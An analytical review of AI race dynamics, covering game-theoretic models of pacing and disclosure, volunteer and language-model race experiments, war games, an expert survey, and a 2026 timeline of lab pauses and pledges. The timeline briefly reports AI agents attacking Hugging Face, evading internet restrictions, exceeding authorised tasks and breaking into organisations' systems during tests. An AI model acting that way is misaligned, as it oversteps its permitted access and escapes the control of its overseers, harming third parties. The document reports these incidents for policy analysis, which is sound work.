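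If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead, the equilibria depend on two thresholds. The first is (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace, since each loses some of its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's. The second is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down against a rival that always races. When the danger is below the first threshold, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. Between the two, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the second, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, so it makes rivals more willing to slow down as well as making AI safer.

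Between the thresholds, the incentive to keep racing may be very small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that briefly slows down against a rival that always races earns only 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. A modest subsidy or liability rule could outweigh that difference.

Developers also use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before anyone responds. The next table uses their formula with invented yearly figures: α = 0.4, β = 0.2, r = 0.3, and safety research at half of top speed.

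| Yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest hidden period at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

Monitoring matters most when firms see a moderate danger. Firms that see little danger won't slow down however closely they watch each other, and those that see great danger will slow down even with poor information. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside each company, could shorten or end the period when rivals can't see what a company is doing.

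### What rivals learn about their positions

An evaluator inside a company would learn how capable its unreleased models are, and it isn't obvious that rivals should know this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, races between sufficiently hostile teams are more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces this result to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. The paper is a draft of work later published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

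In a model where victory is partly a matter of chance, disclosing how close the rivals are has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins. If they learn that they are close, they cut more corners, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. The second effect is stronger when small leads are decisive, which makes secrecy safer. Disclosure usually lowers the risk when luck plays a larger part.

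Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Risk then rises as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because the weaker developer, which usually loses, takes more chances, and partly because each side relies on the other to be careful. Several AI developers now release models of similar quality within months of each other, so disclosing their exact positions could easily make the race worse.

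### Five conditions that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five factors that make it easier for companies to develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same. One is high trust between developers. The other four correspond to payoffs in the stag hunt described earlier. In that game, taking care is a company's best choice only if its rival is likely enough to take care too. Each change in the table, made alone, lowers the required probability from one half to one third.

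| Factor | What it means | Change to the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | Both careful: 4 to 5 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | Careful alone: 1 to 1.5 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival gains little | Fast alone: 3 to 2 |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both go fast | Both fast: 2 to 1.5 |

Fast detection helps mainly through low exposure, because a firm that stops first won't be the only one stopped for long. It also reduces the advantage of secretly speeding up. Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to improve the conditions for cooperation: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They also caution that being first may not be worth much in AI, since latecomers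 can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, companies have less reason to race.

Gan's illustrative calculations suggest that the risk of catastrophe could be much lower when labs have little to gain from beating their rivals. When three labs competed for a prize and ignored the harm to one another, the risk was 75%. It fell to 33% when each lab took full account of that harm but still competed, and to 12% when the contest for the prize was removed but each lab still ignored the harm.

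### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence treat the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Suppose two rivals can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Whoever builds it first gains W if it stays under control, but with probability q it causes a catastrophe in which each side loses D. If the rival pauses, building is better only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently when q is less than W/(W + D). If the rival builds, building is always better, because pausing gives up the chance to win without removing the danger. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when q is above it. This threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W.

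Anyone who thinks human extinction is at all likely, and far worse than losing a race, should therefore see the race as a stag hunt. But the calculation uses the same q and the same ratio for both sides, and leaders may disagree. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 20% and the other at 2%. The second will build whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will build too. Some leaders may also value winning more than the calculation implies, for example if they hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. Even if the race is a stag hunt, it is still an equilibrium for both sides to race.

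In the calculation, only the first system built can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system could cause one too, a pause would be more attractive, because joining the race would add to the danger. If the risk were high enough, a state would do better to pause even alone.

Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model with a frontrunner and a laggard. Racing speeds a state up but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In the case where the two states are level, the winner takes everything and small leads are fairly decisive, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing alone becomes worthwhile at 8.9 times. Between those thresholds, the states are in what they call the world of "Trust", which is a stag hunt. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the thresholds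 to 0.8 and 2.2.

A clear lead makes the leader more cautious and the laggard less so. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it will pause even alone once a catastrophe would be 1.4 times as bad as winning would be good. The laggard won't pause until a catastrophe would be 3.6 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Emery and colleagues found that a wide gap calms a race, but this result suggests that it may calm only the leader.

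The conclusions depend heavily on what a pause means. In Roussel and colleagues' payoffs, when two states pause, one still wins the full prize, at no risk. This is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a moratorium in which nobody builds superintelligence, and it makes pausing look more attractive. The conclusions also depend on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If the risk were 5%, two equal states would pause together only if a catastrophe were 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times.

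Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their model, in which states choose only once, both assign the same cost to a catastrophe, and domestic politics plays no part. They cite opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes as evidence that concern about losing control of AI is rising. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but it doesn't show how leaders weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

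### What monitoring would have to show, and how fast

For a joint stop to work, monitors have to confirm that a rival has stopped developing its models and not only releasing them, because a company can keep training in private. Pacing requires more monitoring. A company that has slowed down is still training, so someone has to compare its internal models with an agreed limit and notice if progress speeds up. Records of chip use could reveal a large training run but would be less useful for detecting methods that get more out of the same chips.

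How fast news must arrive depends on how quickly danger builds up. At the extreme hazard in *Racing to Ruin*, it would have to arrive within weeks to keep the added risk in single figures. At the milder hazards in the table on hidden models, pacing could still work with a delay of six months or more. If trust is low, slightly faster news could even backfire by encouraging each side to wait for the other. A conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that holds only while rivals show the same restraint, could help if it made each side's willingness to stop more credible.

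Accurate information matters too, although these models largely assume it. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that news of a stop is always true. In the pacing model with hidden development, firms can sustain restraint at intermediate levels of danger by threatening to respond to any sign of cheating by racing forever. A single false alarm would therefore end the agreement permanently. A workable agreement would need a way to check disputed findings before anyone responded, and a way to return to pacing afterwards.

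An inspector could report only whether each company had kept to the limit, so that rivals could confirm one another's restraint without learning how close together they were. This would avoid much of the danger that Emery and colleagues see in disclosure between closely matched rivals, though companies would have to trust the inspector with their secrets.

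## Experiments, war games and expert surveys

The formal models assume that developers work out which choice serves them best, but people under pressure may not. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning real companies to race or work alone, so they have used substitutes: volunteers playing a game for small sums, language models playing the same game, professionals acting as governments and companies, and surveys of experts.

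### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs, with each player acting as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Races should therefore have lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when theirs would end.

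Each round paid a few points. The table gives a player's own payoff and then the rival's.

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Most of the reward came at the end, when the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each. Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced the risk, and those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

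In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other never does, the first earns 10.4 points from the rounds and the whole 100-point prize. One Unsafe choice in nine carries a 10% risk of losing all these points, so this player can expect about 99. The rival finishes half a step behind and earns 8.6.

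The first Unsafe choice gains a player so much because even a tiny lead takes the whole prize. But a player who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds against a Safe rival would expect only 12 points. If the rival answers a single Unsafe choice with one of its own, the two tie and each expects 54 points, less than if neither had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 10%, however, two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so only the groups with the higher risks faced a dilemma.

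### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, which stops researchers from presenting a pattern they found later as one they had expected. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would be related to their Unsafe choices.

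The results supported neither prediction. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% group. A winner in the 90% group who chose Unsafe that often had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

The researchers added the 10% group after players did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

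If developers behaved like these players, a liability law that made them pay for more of the damage from accidents might change their conduct less than the simple cost calculation suggests. But real companies might respond more strongly, because the prize in the game was very large compared with the risk from one Unsafe choice, and the sums at stake were small.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

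The researchers then searched the same data for other patterns and labeled their findings exploratory. Anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance, so these findings need testing in a new experiment.

The clearest exploratory finding is that players tended to match their rivals. In a regression that accounts for race position and the player's own earlier choices, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. The effect is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Players who began with an Unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later.

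The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect is barely significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest a slight opposite effect, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no significant effect of race position.

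Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns proves cause and effect. For example, a rival's Unsafe choice may be a reply to what the player did earlier. Still, if a careless step provokes another, visible restraint may also encourage restraint. Conditional commitments rely on this effect. Visibility alone was not enough in this experiment, since players saw every choice their rival had made and still chose Unsafe more often than Safe. They had no way to make a binding agreement.

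The researchers also built a model in which each player follows one of four rules: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy the rival's last choice after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When successful rules spread quickly, the model predicts that nearly all choices will be Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, and almost none at 90%. The volunteers' Unsafe choices showed no such drop between 60% and 90%. The model comes close to their behaviour only when it includes a lot of randomness, so it offers only weak support for any particular explanation.

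The model predicts caution at 90% because the loser never faces the setback. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind throughout. Over nine rounds, this player expects 16.6 points and the winner only 11.8. This makes the game very different from a race to build dangerous AI. It also differs from most of the formal models, in which a catastrophe hurts the losers too.

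Every volunteer had one rival. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful, and it didn't test how they would behave in a race among five. Real companies also have boards, regulators and reputations to consider, and their decisions take months. The results are better evidence about how individuals react to a rival within a race than about how often a company would cut safety work.

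### Language models in the same race

Using language models as players is a cheap way to study larger groups. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had models play the same game and a version for up to five players. Both researchers behind the volunteer experiment also worked on this study, so the two are not independent. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe in races of three to five players, with each model playing against copies of itself.

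| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players rose. This doesn't show that the number is unimportant, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-player races for comparing one rival with several. Adding players also changed the payoffs. When everyone chooses Safe, each player gains 0.33 points a round in a group of three but loses 0.2 in a group of five. The races therefore can't separate the effect of extra rivals from that of poorer rewards, or help to decide between the formal models.

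In the first five rounds of the two-player races, the volunteers chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while rates for the seven models tested ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the volunteers, at 54%, but its choices followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

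People also varied more in how they played. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and the volunteers showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano's play followed just three mostly Safe patterns in 95% of its races. A simulation that used one model for every company would leave out much of this variety, including unusually reckless players, who matter most when the least careful developer determines everyone's risk.

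A model can also produce plausible moves without following the game. The researchers checked 685 answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The test didn't cover the larger models, which may do better.

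The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was a risk-taker, rather than risk-averse, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make the industry in such a simulation reckless or cautious by changing a sentence in the instructions. Among the volunteers, measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with Unsafe play.

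Simulations with AI models as players can help researchers find mistakes in an experiment's design before people take part. They are poor evidence of what companies or governments would do unless researchers first show that the models can follow the game, make similar choices when its wording changes, and react to rivals as people do.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games give human players much more freedom. Participants act as decision-makers in an imagined crisis, and a facilitator decides what their actions lead to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams represent states, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, a team devises up to two policy actions and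 decides which areas of AI research to fund. It can keep either decision secret.

Most games had eight to twelve players. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The players therefore knew more about the subject than most people, but many had probably thought about AI races before playing.

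In the war games, technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies usually sided with their own country, so the race became one between national blocs. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, which may help explain why leads were so hard to keep. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

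Cooperation was harder to achieve, and usually came about only when governments nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic states keep their autonomy. This fits the argument that states race partly because they fear domination by whoever wins.

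The summary of these findings describes frequencies with words such as "generally" and "often", which could mean 25 of the 43 games or 40. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, aided by forms they filled in after 17 of the games. The three also helped to design the game and write the paper, and they compared experiences between games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their own views could have shaped the stories in several ways. For instance, a facilitator decided how safe a team's advanced AI turned out to be, so rushed development would tend to end badly if the facilitator believed that haste is dangerous.

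The rules also start the players in something like a race, with rival teams and formal conditions for victory, so the games can't show how likely a race is in reality. They are more useful for finding moves that formal models leave out. Few of the models allow a losing side to attack the winner, steal its work or secretly break a promise, but informed players repeatedly did all three. In 2023 the designers added a set of AI governance policies that teams could develop during play. The analysis excludes games with these policies, although comparing them with the others could show whether having the policies available makes players cooperate more.

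### What experts expect from competition

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts assessed 24 risks that AI could pose over the following five years, and each rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

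One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest with AI's dangerous capabilities and its use in weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (margin of error 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

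A financial loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths, and the average doesn't show which threshold the experts had in mind. The 24 risks also overlap. A cyberattack made possible by a hurried release, for example, could count under several of them, so adding their percentages would exaggerate the total danger.

The definition is a larger problem for anyone asking whether competition reduces safety, because it assumes that it does. It describes competition as "increasing the risk" of unsafe releases, so the experts were judging how bad the consequences would be. An expert who thought rivalry improves safety had no obvious way to record that view except by giving a low score.

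The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, which limits what the results can show about opinion in China. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

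The experts also considered a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make practical and affordable efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to 7%, less than half its original level. For dangerous capabilities it fell from 21.5% to 12%, a proportionally smaller drop. This suggests that the experts thought the harm from competition was relatively easy to reduce. However, the survey didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have had liability laws in mind and another a treaty.

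The survey also covered the main danger of having too few developers, the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI. The experts rated its severity at 3.47, almost the same as competitive dynamics. They put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 18%, falling only to 11% with mitigation. Some measures, such as merging developers, could reduce one of these risks while increasing the other. Because the experts rated each risk separately, their answers don't show how much concentration they would accept in return for less competition.

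## What companies did when caution cost them ground

Volunteers in an online race tended to copy a rival's careless move. It is harder to observe whether companies copy a rival's caution, but there were several chances to do so in 2025 and 2026, when leading developers paused training, held back models and invited in outside inspectors. If restraint spreads between rivals, some of these acts should have led other companies to slow down too.

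In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead thinks that none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because researchers would have had little use for the extra time, since the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

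### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies now allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

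Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace of development.

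That argument is reasonable for one company, but the rule works badly if everyone adopts it. If two developers are level and both follow it, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, however dangerous both believe their models to be. The rule calls for a pause mainly when one developer is far ahead, which is also when, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader is most willing to stop alone. OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, because one careless release could lead a second company to lower its safeguards. This is close to Polborn's model, where the least strict player sets the level for everyone.

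In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if its leading rivals did the same "in a verifiable manner". Felstead notes that Anthropic also wanted developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules for starting and ending the pause. Such a conditional commitment could raise standards and sustain restraint in a stag hunt. But Anthropic stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and nobody has built a system that could verify a pause across companies.

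### Pauses and what followed them

| Date in 2026 | Act | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | A lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace | OpenAI had had a competitor clause since 2025 |
| July | Over 1,000 employees of frontier companies sign a letter on pacing | Competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone | The heads of four companies back the idea in September |
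| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Anthropic pauses some training after incidents of its own; SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises access to embedded evaluators | Outsiders must be able to check a company's conduct | OpenAI makes the same promise |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent evaded internet restrictions, and the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | By the end of November, Google releases four Gemini 4 models and Anthropic two new Claude models |
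| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | The industry should police itself | Rivals sign together |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | It needs time to improve security and alignment | OpenAI proposes shared limits on the same day |

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest cases of a leading developer stopping work. In late July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of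 its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Anthropic did suspend some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, but its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, which gave it a reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they meant to slow this work, not stop it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November,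 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals.

Release dates, however, are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. A model released in October may have finished its main training months earlier, and the developer may have slowed down since. A proper test would compare when each company started its large training runs with when it had planned to start them, but companies seldom publish either date.

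OpenAI's own pauses are also hard to interpret, because each followed a loss of control over its agents. Even a monopolist might pause publicly after such a failure, to avoid another attack, lawsuits or new regulation, or to win back some trust. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and a company that wants credit for its caution has reason to stress what it gave up. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will stop work after a serious incident, but they don't show whether it would stop because of a forecast of danger while a rival carried on.

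### Pledges that rivals matched

By 29 July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement on the speed of AI development. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

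John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement helped create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. The signatures may make developers in a stag hunt trust one another a little more, but most signatories don't decide when their company trains its next model.

Amodei went further in his September essay, arguing that AI's growing role in building its successors, together with the Hugging Face attack, made it necessary to slow the growth of capabilities. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but they were endorsing a general aim. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he set no number for how fast progress should be, so a company can release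 a new model every month and still claim to be pacing.

The essay did contain one specific promise, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators from organisations such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI soon promised the same. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but says the companies aren't giving the full access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, evaluators may still catch breaches of safety rules, but they will be less able to confirm that a company has slowed its research.

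This is the best example of one company's restraint spreading to another, and it was a relatively easy kind of restraint to adopt. Admitting outside evaluators exposes a company's secrets to a few people, but it doesn't delay the next model. A company can also admit them without consulting its competitors, as the law firm Holland & Knight points out in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Amodei thinks good practices often spread in this way, which he calls a race to the top. When new employees join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no data, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may cite the practice because it helps them get the job. The mechanism could work well for practices that attract staff. It is less likely to work for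 a long delay, because a company that delays could lose its lead and become less attractive to the same people.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary, and a signatory would face no legal penalty for breaking it. The auditors' reports could still give rivals some assurance about one another, provided that companies see one another's results. Meta signed although its chief executive had doubted the need for a general slowdown.

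### A six-week delay and a request for law

Anthropic's caution set it back most in the autumn, when it postponed pretraining for its next Claude from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The company also put new frontier releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay, for example, would use up half of a three-month lead.

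This delay is a cleaner test than OpenAI's pauses because Amodei said no incident had triggered it. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's original schedule, and Amodei announced the delay while arguing for legislation, when a sacrifice would make his case more convincing. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, whereas AI stocks had fallen in the days after his September essay. One day's trading has many causes, but the rise suggests investors will tolerate a short delay.

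Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists other steps Anthropic took. The company moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions). More than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research, were due to join them. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

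Amodei asked Congress for five things. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block its release. All frontier companies would have to host embedded evaluators. Under a speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't propose values for these thresholds.

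Anthropic already applies a speed limit to itself, but it lasts only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period the company wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much more caution Anthropic will accept if its rivals have to accept it too, and it is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's post on the same day. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The two executives complained of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the monitoring problem that Fudenberg and Koh analyse.

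To help solve it, OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies could compare scores only if they tested their models on the same text and none of the models had seen it in training. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how well a model hacks or plans, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. Disclosure also carries a risk, because in Emery and colleagues' model, rivals who learn that they are close together cut more corners.

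In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. Neither company offered to stop altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

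### Evidence of haste, and a case against slowing together

Competition has sometimes led companies to test or release models faster. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that the company had given staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. In December 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2 to answer Google's Gemini 3. The first report is stronger evidence of harm to safety because it concerns the tests themselves, whereas a company can launch early without skipping any tests.

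Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, no agreement is necessary because each company can hold back a product that isn't ready. That works for faults that would hurt a company's own customers or reputation, but less well when most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

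### Would the rules protect large firms?

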